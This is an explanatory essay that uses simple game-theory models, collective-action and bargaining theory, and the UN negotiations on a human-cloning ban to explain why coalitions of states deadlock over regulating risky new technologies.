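# Why International Coalitions Deadlock over the Risks of New Technology

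## What a deadlock in an international coalition is

A coalition is a group of governments that must act together to achieve a goal. It may be a treaty conference, a military alliance or a small group of states. It is deadlocked when its members keep negotiating but no proposal gets the support it needs. Coalitions have deadlocked over new technologies even when every member called the technology dangerous, and the attempt to ban human cloning is one of the clearest examples.

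In December 2001 the United Nations General Assembly set up a committee, open to all member states, to consider a convention against reproductive cloning, which means cloning to produce a child. More than three years later, Singapore's delegate told the Assembly that states were unanimous in wanting to ban it, according to the United Nations press release on the final vote. But they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone an embryo for medical research and never implant it. Costa Rica proposed a convention against every form of human cloning. Britain wanted a joint ban on reproductive cloning that let each state permit therapeutic cloning under strict controls. By autumn 2003 delegates had two draft resolutions to consider, one with 45 sponsors, including Costa Rica, Italy and the United States, and one with 14, including Britain, China and Japan.

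The Assembly's legal committee voted on neither draft. Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate until 2005, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The roll call in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* shows that all 14 sponsors of the smaller group's draft voted to postpone, while none of the other draft's 45 sponsors did. In March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against human cloning, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain's delegate said the other camp's refusal to compromise had prevented a convention. Costa Rica's delegate said a small group of states had made consensus impossible by rejecting any reference to human life.

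### Terms

The status quo is whatever continues if the talks produce nothing. For cloning, it was a patchwork of national laws under which Britain could continue its research. Governments judge a proposal against the status quo rather than the treaty they would have written. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the example of an American congresswoman who disliked the 1986 tax bill but supported it because the alternative was no tax reform.

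A win-set is the set of agreements that can beat the status quo. Putnam defined it for a single country, as all the international agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. An agreement between countries has to lie inside every party's win-set, so a coalition's win-set is the set of agreements that everyone whose assent the decision requires prefers to the status quo. If the parties' win-sets do not overlap, even skilful diplomats cannot find an agreement acceptable to all of them.

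A veto player is anyone who must agree before a change can happen. Some veto players are governments, and others are bodies within a country, such as the United States Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote to be approved. Such a body need not be democratic. Putnam mentions the Japanese military's special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

Under consensus, a proposal passes when no member formally objects, so any single member can block it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, works this way. All 128 of its parties have to agree, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* (2026). The cloning talks stalled even though a majority could adopt a text, partly because a majority in the Assembly cannot make the minority join a convention. Britain told the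 Assembly that even the declaration would not change its policy.

A holdout is a member that withholds its assent, either to get better terms or because it prefers no agreement. The others may try to win it over with a side payment, which is money, technology or a concession on another matter. Several members can also exchange concessions. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. Putnam argues that the package was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding.

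### Three situations that look alike

From outside, a deadlock looks like governments failing to agree. At least three different situations can look this way, and simple games with two states show how they differ. In the tables below, State 1 chooses a row and State 2 a column. Each cell lists State 1's payoff first and State 2's second. The numbers only rank the outcomes from worst to best.

In one kind of deadlock, no agreement exists that all the parties whose consent is required prefer to the status quo. Game theorists use the word "Deadlock" only for this situation, which is narrower than its everyday meaning.

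| | State 2 restrains | State 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **State 1 refuses** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever State 2 does, State 1 does better by refusing. It gets 3 instead of 1 if State 2 restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if State 2 refuses. The same holds for State 2, so both refuse, and both are better off than they would have been under a pact. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. He adds that one government with this preference is enough to cause deadlock. If only State 1 prefers mutual refusal to mutual restraint, coordination cannot make both states better off unless someone changes the payoffs.

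Delegates in this position rarely say that they want no agreement. They are more likely to dispute the agenda, the mandate or the definitions. The weapons convention's review conference in November 2026 was to decide whether to open treaty talks on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. A government in a Deadlock game would behave this way, but so might a holdout waiting for a better offer.

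Sometimes several agreements would be better than the status quo, but the members disagree over which to adopt. Suppose the only options are agreement A, which State 1 prefers, and agreement B, which State 2 prefers.

| | State 2 backs A | State 2 backs B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 backs A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 backs B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Either agreement would be stable once the two states had settled on it, since if one state switched alone, its payoff would drop to 0. But each would prefer that the other gave way, and both get nothing while they wait. The delegates all say they want a treaty, but they circulate rival drafts with lists of sponsors and fight over which text the chair will put first. They also explain how little their parliaments would accept. Putnam points out that this helps them bargain, because a negotiator is harder to push around when their win-set, the range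 of agreements that could be approved at home, looks small.

The cloning talks looked like this contest but do not quite fit the table, in which State 1 prefers B, at 1, to nothing, at 0. In 2003 the sponsors of the narrower approach voted for delay rather than risk a vote on the total ban, and the advocates of a total ban never settled for a treaty against the one practice that everybody condemned. Taken at face value, these choices mean that each camp ranked the other's treaty below the status quo, which would make the coalition's win-set empty. But the motion only postponed the question, and a camp that still hoped to get its own text later would have voted the same way, so the roll call is consistent with either explanation.

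In the remaining situation, the prisoner's dilemma, the members agree on what to do but expect someone to break or exploit the agreement.

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State 1 refuses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Refusing is again the better choice whatever the other side does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so in a game played only once both states refuse. This time both end up worse off than under mutual restraint, which would have given each of them 3 instead of 1. If cheating on a cooperative partner were worth 2 instead of 4, the game would be a milder one called the stag hunt. Each state would then restrain itself if it trusted the other to do the same, so reassurance would be enough to solve the problem.

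Delegates who fear cheating argue about inspection, penalties and who disarms first. They may also doubt that a sincere partner can keep its promise. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get its promise ratified at home. At Bonn, negotiators worried mainly about involuntary defection and pressed President Carter on whether he could deliver. Nothing in the accord protected Germany and Japan against American cheating, yet they enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices.

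An observer who sees two states refuse to restrain themselves cannot tell a Deadlock game from a prisoner's dilemma, because both games end in mutual refusal. Suppose perfect inspectors made it impossible for either state to refuse alone, so that the two could only restrain themselves together or refuse together. In the prisoner's dilemma they would sign an agreement, because mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and mutual refusal only 1. In Deadlock they would still refuse, because mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual refusal 2. Inspectors would make no difference in the contest between A and B, since neither state was planning to cheat.

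Oye, crediting the political scientist Harrison Wagner, recommends that analysts who see conflict first check whether governments have a mutual interest at all before asking why they failed to realise it. This guards against a common bias, since scholars study the prisoner's dilemma far more than Deadlock, where the outcome follows so directly from the preferences that little is left to explain. But governments that want better terms have good reason to pretend that the status quo suits them, and an analyst who always suspects Deadlock first will sometimes believe them.

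### What a new technology adds

All of this also applies to tariffs and fishing quotas, but new technologies make agreement harder in four further ways. The best known concerns timing, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this happens partly because more people and firms gain an interest in the technology as it spreads.

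In the early half of the dilemma, a coalition's governments are guessing at the numbers in their payoff tables, and may guess differently. One sees a prisoner's dilemma where another sees no danger worth a treaty. By the late half, the technology's users have become veto players at home. The dilemma is only a tendency, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes decades of success in controlling such risks in the United States and other industrial democracies, especially where a novel machine did harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and where a few competent operators ran the dangerous facilities, as in nuclear power and civil aviation. Newly discovered mechanisms of harm and diffuse, hard-to-define capabilities proved more difficult to control. Most of the successes also had the backing of a national regulator, which a coalition of sovereign states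 lacks.

The civil and military uses of a technology, or its permitted and forbidden ones, may also be impossible to separate. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that states cooperate more easily when defensive postures differ from offensive ones, since a government can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours. The same reasoning extends to technologies with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Inspectors cannot tell who is cheating if a ban exempts the useful applications, but a ban wide enough for them to check removes those applications too. Therapeutic and reproductive cloning, for example, both begin with a cloned embryo. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, raise a similar problem. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) observes that the public record does not always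 establish how far humans took part in a particular attack.

Members also differ in what they can do with the technology. A government with no prospect of building a weapon gives up nothing by renouncing it, while the leading developer may give up an advantage. In the talks of November 2026, more than 100 states called for new law on autonomous weapons, while Russia led the opposition and the United States hesitated to commit to a binding protocol. Antena 3, citing *The Guardian*, reported that both had invested heavily in AI warfare. But capability does not determine a government's position. According to the same report, China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one.

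Finally, the status quo can change during the talks. After more than a decade of discussion, the review conference of 2026 agreed to two more years of work, and Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots objected that armies were already deploying the technology on the battlefield. If State 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above gained such a lead during the talks that mutual refusal became worth 3.5 to it instead of 1, it would prefer the status quo to mutual restraint, which would still be worth 3. A problem that inspectors could have solved would then have become a Deadlock game. The status quo can also get worse. An accident that frightened every government might enlarge the win-set, so members who expect one have a reason to keep the talks going.

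Researchers and diplomats explain deadlocks in four main ways. The first is free-riding, in which each member wants the danger reduced but hopes the others will make the sacrifices needed to reduce it. The second is bargaining, in which the members all want an agreement but prefer different ones, and wait for each other to give way. The third explanation is that decision rules require too many governments or domestic bodies to consent. The fourth is that some governments cannot get an agreement accepted at home or do not want one.

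## The view that members leave the cost to others

A government that gives up a dangerous technology bears the whole loss, but every country becomes safer, including those that gave up nothing. On the free-riding view, this is enough to make coalitions fail, even when no member is hostile or mistaken about the danger.

### Large groups and unequal burdens

The American economist Mancur Olson made the general case in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which concerns collective or public goods, benefits that nobody can feasibly withhold from those who did not contribute. In a very large group, each member's share of the benefit is so small that usually no one has a reason to contribute voluntarily, which is why states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. The members of a small group may each gain enough to make real sacrifices, but they still contribute too little,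 because each weighs the full cost of contributing more against only its own share of the benefit.

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied this reasoning to organisations of states. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with Big Atlantis valuing defence more. Without the alliance, Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy 40. As allies, each benefits from whatever the other buys. Once Big Atlantis has bought 100 units, Little Atlantis has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys none. The alliance stops at 100 units, even though one more would be worth more to the two countries together than it would cost. The split is less extreme if Little Atlantis spends some of its savings on defence, but Big Atlantis still pays more than its share.

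NATO in 1964 roughly fitted this pattern. Among 14 members, those with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of national product on defence, from 9.0 percent in the United States down to 1.7 percent in Luxembourg. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, was an exception at 7.7 percent. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and under the theory, governments pay for benefits that they alone enjoy.

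NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots offer a more telling comparison. Governments divided these costs by negotiated percentages, so a member that wanted one more depot paid only part of the price. Smaller economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on these facilities (a correlation of −0.54). The pattern had reversed under a different cost-sharing rule, even though the allies and their enemy were the same. But Olson and Zeckhauser admit that the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the host countries' property, which gave many smaller members a private reason to pay. Figures for 14 countries are not enough to separate the two causes.

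None of this amounts to deadlock, since NATO did have an army, though a smaller one than its members said they needed. Restraint is also harder to supply than defence in one respect, because a large ally can defend a small one but cannot renounce a technology on its behalf. A treaty of restraint therefore depends mainly on how many states join.

### Why a treaty stops growing

No third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states, so an agreement lasts only if its members want to stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett concluded from this, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), that such agreements can do little to improve on what countries would have done separately when many of them share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a simpler version that readers can work through by hand.

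In a model with ten identical states, each contribution takes 1 unit from the contributor and gives every state, including the contributor, 0.3 units. A state that contributes alone loses 0.7, so none will. If all ten contribute, each gives up 1 and receives 3, a net gain of 2.

In Barrett's model, states first decide whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then choose together whether to contribute, and the outsiders choose separately. The outsiders never contribute, because each would pay 1 to get back 0.3. A group of k signatories contributes only if each member's benefit, 0.3k, exceeds the cost of 1. Three members would get only 0.9 each, but four would get 1.2, so a coalition of four contributes and each member gains 0.2.

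None of the four would leave. If one did, the other three would no longer find it worthwhile to contribute and would stop, so the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.2. If a fifth state joined, each member would gain 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the fifth state would then leave, because the other four would carry on without it and it would get 1.2 without contributing. Every other outsider stays out for the same reason.

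The stable coalition has four members. Each member gains 0.2 and each of the six outsiders gains 1.2, for a total of 8. If all ten had contributed, the total would have been 20.

One remedy would be for all ten states to sign and agree that if any state leaves, the rest will stop, but nobody would believe the threat. If one state left, the other nine could gain 1.7 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would have good reason to meet again and renegotiate. For the same reason, a rule that the treaty takes effect only when all ten states have ratified it would not be credible, though a threshold of four would be.

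In Barrett's model, signatories keep every promise they make, so cheating does not explain this result. When he let the states play repeatedly and cheat, the limit in a case like this one was the same. The worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider, so a threat that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating. But it is hard to find a threat that the others would be willing to carry out.

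The stable size changes with the problem, because it is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. In the table, there are still ten states and the cost is still 1. Only the benefit each contribution gives every state changes.

| Benefit to each state | Stable coalition | Total gain with that coalition | Total gain if all ten contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 9 | 1.8 | 2 |
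| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

Nearly every state joins when contributions do little good, but then there is little to gain. When contributions do a great deal of good, two members are enough to make contributing worthwhile, and the other eight states stay out. Barrett concludes that states cooperate least where they would gain most from it. This is true of the share of the possible gain that they achieve, which falls from 90 to 20 percent in this example. But the absolute gain rises from 1.8 to 10, so a small coalition can be well worth having.

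The model leaves out a lot, including differences between states and their ability to link a treaty to other matters, for instance by restricting trade with outsiders. It also does not determine which four states will sign. Each would rather be one of the six that do not, and if they decide one after another, the first six refuse and the last four are left to contribute. A government therefore has good reason to commit early to staying out if it can. If several try this at once, the talks may stall even though a coalition of four would benefit everybody.

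### When one absentee undoes everything

The discussion so far has assumed that every contribution does some good on its own. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not work this way. Some follow a weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution determines how much everybody gets, so any member can limit what everyone gets by contributing little. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, argue that national measures to contain the coronavirus had this structure.

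Suppose each of the ten states gains 3 if all ten act, and nothing if any state fails to. Each state that acts still gives up 1. Free-riding is now pointless, because a state that stays out destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy without acting. If a government is certain that the other nine will act, it acts too, for a net gain of 2.

But a government can't be certain that the other nine will act. If each is 95 percent likely to act, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63 percent. The expected benefit is 63 percent of 3, or 1.89, which leaves a net gain of 0.89 after subtracting the cost of 1. If each is only 85 percent likely to act, the chance that all nine do falls to 23 percent and the expected benefit to 0.69. Acting would then bring an expected loss of about 0.31, so a sensible government refuses, even though it wants the agreement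 and would never exploit the others.

The break-even point is about 88.5 percent. With a single partner it would be 33 percent, and with 99 partners almost 99 percent. Large groups are at a disadvantage here, as they are in Olson's account, but here the reason is that each extra member is one more that might not do its part. The obstacle is distrust, as in the stag hunt, and it can reinforce itself, because a government that doubts the others seems less reliable to them.

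Experiments give some support to this distinction. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) noted that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and suggested that not all public goods are simple sums of contributions. Their own subjects, who moved in sequence, behaved much as theory predicts, free-riding least under the weakest-link rule. But such groups may still fail. According to Caparrós and Finus, experiments contradict the assumption that players can easily coordinate in weakest-link games, even when all the players are identical. Moving in sequence also removes some of the doubt about what others will do, while governments often have to commit before they know.

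Many real problems combine free-riding with a lack of assurance. Barrett writes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that countries are tempted to free-ride on others' emissions cuts, but also that each may be unwilling to cut without assurance that the others will. A government that refuses because it lacks assurance will change its mind if it learns to trust the others, but a free-rider with the same trust will find it safer to stay out, unless the agreement would collapse without it.

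### High compliance and shallow treaties

Most governments keep most of the treaties they sign, with very little enforcement. This seems hard to reconcile with the view that governments exploit each other whenever they can. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded from it that violations usually result from unclear texts or a lack of administrative capacity, and that governments should treat violations as problems to solve together.

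Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to show that cutting rehearsals does no harm, so she counts the wrong notes at concerts. The orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than the others. But they may have switched to easier music, in which case her count doesn't measure the value of rehearsing. Governments also choose how demanding their treaties are. If they expect a demanding treaty to fail, they write an easy one and then comply with it.

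Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two states with tariffs of 100 percent, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperation as the agreed cuts get deeper. A 5 percent cut holds if each state answers a violation by suspending the agreement for two periods. A cut of 37.19 percent holds only if the suspension is permanent, and no punishment of this kind can sustain a deeper one. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the link between depth and punishment applies more widely.

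Cold War arms control fits the argument. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at about the existing number. The second, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. For oil tankers, enforcement changed. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged far more oil at sea than the rules allowed. Governments then required separate ballast tanks and could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. But checking a ship's tanks is also easier than catching it discharging oil, so the penalties don't explain all of the improvement.

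The deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain this way, because the treaties had no strong penalties. Downs and colleagues respond that the Soviet political system was changing, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. They also concede that new technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A treaty may therefore be shallow because its members wanted little change, rather than because they feared cheating. Barrett also objects that Downs and colleagues treat cheating on a treaty and refusing to join one as the same problem, when refusing to join may be the greater obstacle.

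### Talks that collapse before there is a deal

The main objection to this view is that many talks collapse before anyone has a deal to cheat on. The cloning negotiators, for example, fought over embryo research, and neither camp's main complaint was that the other would break its word.

Defenders of the free-riding view can reply that governments look ahead. Downs and colleagues write that states rarely spend much time negotiating agreements that members will continually violate. In Barrett's model, states likewise work out who would contribute before they decide whether to sign. If governments expect free-riding, its effects should show up early in the talks, as modest offers, exemptions and demands that rivals commit first. The talks can therefore fail before anyone has had the chance to cheat.

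This reply explains weak drafts and missing signatures better than it explains the cloning dispute, in which one camp wanted a wider ban than the other would accept. A free-rider would be expected to offer too little restraint, but it has no obvious reason to demand more or to stop other states from going ahead with a treaty. In the ten-state example, the six outsiders gain six times as much as the members, so a free-rider ought to welcome a treaty it does not intend to join. It might still obstruct the talks if it expected the members to put pressure on outsiders later. Otherwise, a government that tries to keep a treaty from being written, as Russia did in the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, probably objects to something in the treaty.

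## The view that members want different agreements

A government may want a treaty and intend to comply with it, yet reject the current draft because it hopes for a better one. On the bargaining view, coalitions usually stall for this reason.

### Power and the choice of terms

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner made this case in "Life on the Pareto Frontier" (1991), which dealt with international communications. The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements that can't be changed to help one party without hurting another. Krasner focused on where on the frontier states would end up, while most scholars had asked how states could reach it when each was tempted to cheat. According to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Krasner held that contests like the one between agreements A and B above are more common than problems of cheating.

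Suppose two neighbouring countries want the same radio frequencies. If both broadcast on them, neither gets a clear signal, so almost any division would be better for both than none. They will still quarrel over who gets the larger share, and in Krasner's view the more powerful state wins. Fearon calls a state more powerful if it loses less from having no agreement, because it can wait longer. A small country where most people watch cable television could therefore outlast a large one that depends on broadcasting.

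### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

James Fearon, another American political scientist, argued that states nearly always face a dispute over terms and then a problem of cheating. Scholars had tended to ask which of the two a given problem was. In Fearon's model, two states face a contest like the one between A and B. In the bargaining phase, each holds out until one concedes and the other gets the agreement it wanted. In the enforcement phase, they carry out the agreement, and each can gain by cheating until the other notices, after which both stop cooperating for good.

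How states act in either phase depends on their discount rate, which measures how much less they value a benefit that comes a year later. States with a low rate care a lot about later years (a long "shadow of the future"). Earlier theorists thought this helped cooperation, because a state that cares about the future loses more when its cheating ends the agreement. Fearon found that caring about the future also makes states bargain harder.

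In an example with simpler numbers than his, the side that gets its preferred agreement receives 3 a year and the other side receives 1. Both receive 0 until one concedes.

The enforcement phase works as the earlier theorists expected. Suppose a side that cheats receives 4 a year until the other side finds out, and 0 from then on. The side with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat, since it has only 1 a year to lose. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it will keep the agreement if it expects to be caught within 2.9 years. At 40 percent, it cares less about later losses and will keep the agreement only if it expects to be caught within about nine months. If the two sides split the gains equally, at 2 a year each, the agreement would hold at 10 percent even if cheating took almost seven years to discover.

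In the bargaining phase, a side that waits one more year gives up the 1 it could have had by conceding. It gains only if the other side concedes during that year, and then it gets 3 a year instead of 1. At a discount rate of 10 percent, an extra 2 a year forever is worth 20 today, so waiting breaks even when the other side has a 1 in 20 chance of conceding during the year. Each side would hold out if that chance were higher and concede at once if it were lower, so in a standoff that could go either way, each must concede at a rate of 5 percent a year, which is the discount rate times 1/(3 − 1). With two sides, the chance that one of them concedes is about 10 percent a year, and the average delay is 10 years.

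| Discount rate | Yearly cost to each side of having no agreement | Worse-off side complies if caught within | Each side's yearly rate of conceding | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 2.9 years | 5% | 10 years |
| 40% | 0 | 0.7 years | 20% | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 1 | 5.1 years | 10% | 5 years |

Patient governments can sustain an agreement that is harder to monitor, but they take four times as long to reach it. In the last row, each side loses 1 a year without an agreement, on top of the benefits it is missing. This doubles the loss from waiting, which halves the delay, and it also makes cheating less attractive.

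The standoff wastes half of what the agreement is worth. At a discount rate of 10 percent, an immediate agreement would be worth 40 to the two sides together, but in the standoff each side can expect only 10, the amount it would get by conceding at once. The wasted share is also half at a rate of 40 percent, because more patient governments wait longer but mind each year of delay less. People are exposed to a dangerous technology for four times as long when governments are more patient, with an expected wait of 10 years at the 10 percent rate and 2.5 years at 40 percent.

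Even in this example, the delay can be short. If both governments expect the same one to give way, it does so immediately. The delay also shrinks when the two agreements are closer in value. If each government valued its preferred agreement at 2.1 and the other at 1.9, instead of 3 and 1, the average wait would be about six months.

### Deadlines, compromises and the arms race

Fearon's examples from trade look much like this. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, negotiators made their key concessions in May 1967, just before American negotiating authority expired. In trade talks over the following decades, deadlines that negotiators set for themselves had little effect. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, even the expiry of American negotiating authority did not produce a deal between the United States and the European Community, each of which was waiting for the other to back down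 over farm subsidies. Both expected the result to bind them for many years, so each had reason to hold out for better terms.

But these cases cannot show that bargaining is a bigger obstacle than cheating. As Fearon points out, governments that expect cheating have no reason to negotiate seriously. Anyone who studies only serious negotiations will therefore find many disputes over terms and few over enforcement.

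The Cold War arms race shows how hard it is to identify the motive behind a standoff. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred the risk of an unlimited race to any agreement they could conceivably reach, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. Fearon cites a June 1955 memo in which the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its advantage for little in return. On this reading, Dulles was waiting for better terms. Either motive would have led the United States to refuse an agreement in 1955.

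A more basic difficulty is that governments can usually compromise. In the example above, an agreement that paid each side 2 a year would be worth 20 to each, twice what it can expect from the standoff. Fearon concedes that when states know each other's payoffs and can propose any division, standard models predict immediate agreement whatever the discount rate. He suggests that real governments may find it hard to make new offers, because each one needs the support of ministries and interest groups at home. Private information can also cause delay, but models that combine it with flexible offers give conflicting results. In some, a longer shadow of the future lengthens the delay, and in others it removes it. Fearon could not measure governments' discount rates to test them. He instead compared border disputes, where settlements last and standoffs are long, with short-lived arrangements such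 as joint intervention in currency markets, but the two kinds of case differ in many other ways.

### An experiment on the dark side of the future

Laboratory experiments avoid the measurement problem because the experimenter can set the shadow of the future. Tingley (2011) did this in *The Dark Side of the Future*, using a game in which one player grows stronger. He tested a related mechanism, in which people reject a deal because they fear what a stronger partner will do later. In Fearon's standoff, neither side's strength changes, and both sides wait.

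In each round of the game, player A proposed how to divide a resource worth 1, and player B accepted or refused. If B refused, both players lost 0.2 and a lottery decided who kept the whole resource for every remaining round. B had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30 percent afterwards. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. The chance of continuing was 30 percent for one group of 36 students and 70 percent for another.

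B should have accepted any first offer above about 0.73 if the game was likely to end soon, but refused even the whole resource if it was likely to continue. When the game was likely to continue, accepting the whole resource was worth 1.56 on average, counting the poor offers B could expect later, while refusing and entering the lottery at once was worth 2.13. A would have liked to promise B a bigger share in later rounds, but B had no reason to believe a promise that A would soon be strong enough to break.

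The students played the game against each of their partners twice. The first time, they refused about equally often in both groups. The second time, they refused 63 percent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among offers of at least 0.7, where the theory predicted the sharpest contrast, they refused 61 percent and 35 percent, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Tingley attributed the change to learning, but the students never came close to the theory's exact predictions. Offers in the group with the shorter expected game averaged only 0.63 the second time, which helps to explain why so many students refused. Diplomats with ministries behind them may not behave as students did for a few dollars.

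### Why side payments may not settle it

If one side cares more about the terms, it could pay the other to accept its preferred terms. In the example, the side that gets 3 could hand over 1 a year, leaving each with 2. Such payments have helped protect the ozone layer, for instance, but they can fail for several reasons.

The payer has to know what the other government would accept, which depends on how well that government would do without an agreement. The other government has a strong incentive to exaggerate this. In one version of Fearon's model, each state loses between 1 and 2 a year without an agreement, and only the state itself knows the exact figure. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state that loses 1.2 a year holds out for up to 11 years, while one that loses 1.8 gives up after little more than one. A long wait therefore shows that a state can manage without an agreement. A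 generous early payment would avoid the delay, but it would also reward states that were bluffing, and in a large coalition other members might start to hold out for payments of their own.

Either side may also doubt that the other will keep the agreement. A government that gives up a technology today in return for money over 20 years depends on the payer's future parliaments to keep paying. If it gets all the money at the start, the payer has to worry that it will resume the research. The problem is worse when the agreement changes who is stronger, as in Tingley's game. A country that leads in a technology can promise to share the benefits once the others have stopped developing it, but by then the others would have little left to bargain with.

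Some disagreements cannot be settled by offering one side something in return. A government that considers an act to be killing will not permit it in exchange for cheaper oil, and may take the offer as an insult. Compromise is also hard when each side thinks the other's position is wrong in principle. Both difficulties arose in the United Nations talks on cloning.

### The cloning talks in full

The talks on reproductive cloning began with a proposal from France and Germany. According to United Nations records from the time, delegates still had not agreed on a mandate for the negotiators by the end of the 2002 session, and the legal committee postponed the matter until the following autumn.

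The two drafts of 2003 were mandates of this kind, for treaties still to be written. Costa Rica's draft, which called for a total ban, would have encouraged states to stop research on human cloning until the treaty was ready. According to The Washington Times (2003), the United States had helped to write this draft, which was stricter than American law. Belgium's narrower draft would have led to a treaty requiring each state to control other forms of cloning through a ban, a moratorium or legislation.

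According to the United Nations press release on the meeting, Belgium's delegate supported Iran's motion to postpone the question for two years. He said that voting on either draft would be divisive and that scientific progress might clarify the debate. Iran was speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference. Uganda was a member, but it also sponsored the total ban, and its delegate said the matter was too urgent to wait. Nigeria's delegate recalled that the committee had already put the question off for a year and asked whether four years would be next.

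The motion passed by a single vote, but the advocates of a total ban tried to reverse the result in the full Assembly. They submitted a new draft that would have restarted the negotiations in 2004 and declared that states would prohibit all human cloning until a treaty was ready. In December 2003, after negotiations that the United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda* describes as intensive, the Assembly set this draft aside and shortened the delay to one year. Britain's delegate complained about the attempt to overturn the committee's vote and said his country would never join a global ban on therapeutic cloning.

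By autumn 2004, support for the total ban had grown. The Associated Press's *Italy offers compromise on cloning* reported 62 sponsors for Costa Rica's draft. Belgium's draft had the support of 19 other countries, according to Times Higher Education's *Nations remain divided over human cloning ban*.

In the United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2005), which covers the debate that October, Costa Rica's delegate said there was no essential difference between an embryo and an adult, and that scientists should not create embryos to destroy them. He also argued that research cloning and reproductive cloning used indistinguishable techniques, so allowing the first would help unscrupulous scientists attempt the second. The draft encouraged governments to spend money on the health problems of developing countries instead of on cloning. This was the closest thing to a side payment on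 offer, but it gave countries such as Britain nothing in exchange for giving up their research.

Belgium's delegate replied that his draft left every state free to ban all cloning at home. He said that the countries that did the research, whose membership was crucial, would not join Costa Rica's convention. Britain's delegate confirmed that his country would not negotiate or sign such a convention. Turkey, speaking for the Islamic Conference, wanted to ban reproductive cloning but warned that a vote on either draft would drive away many of the states the treaty needed.

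The delegates then waited for the American presidential election on 2 November, in which cloning research was an issue. Neither camp could gather enough support for a treaty, so Italy, one of the sponsors of the total ban, proposed a non-binding declaration. The United States abandoned its campaign for a total-ban treaty, as Progress Educational Trust's *UN sidesteps international cloning ban* reported. On 19 November the committee replaced both drafts with Italy's.

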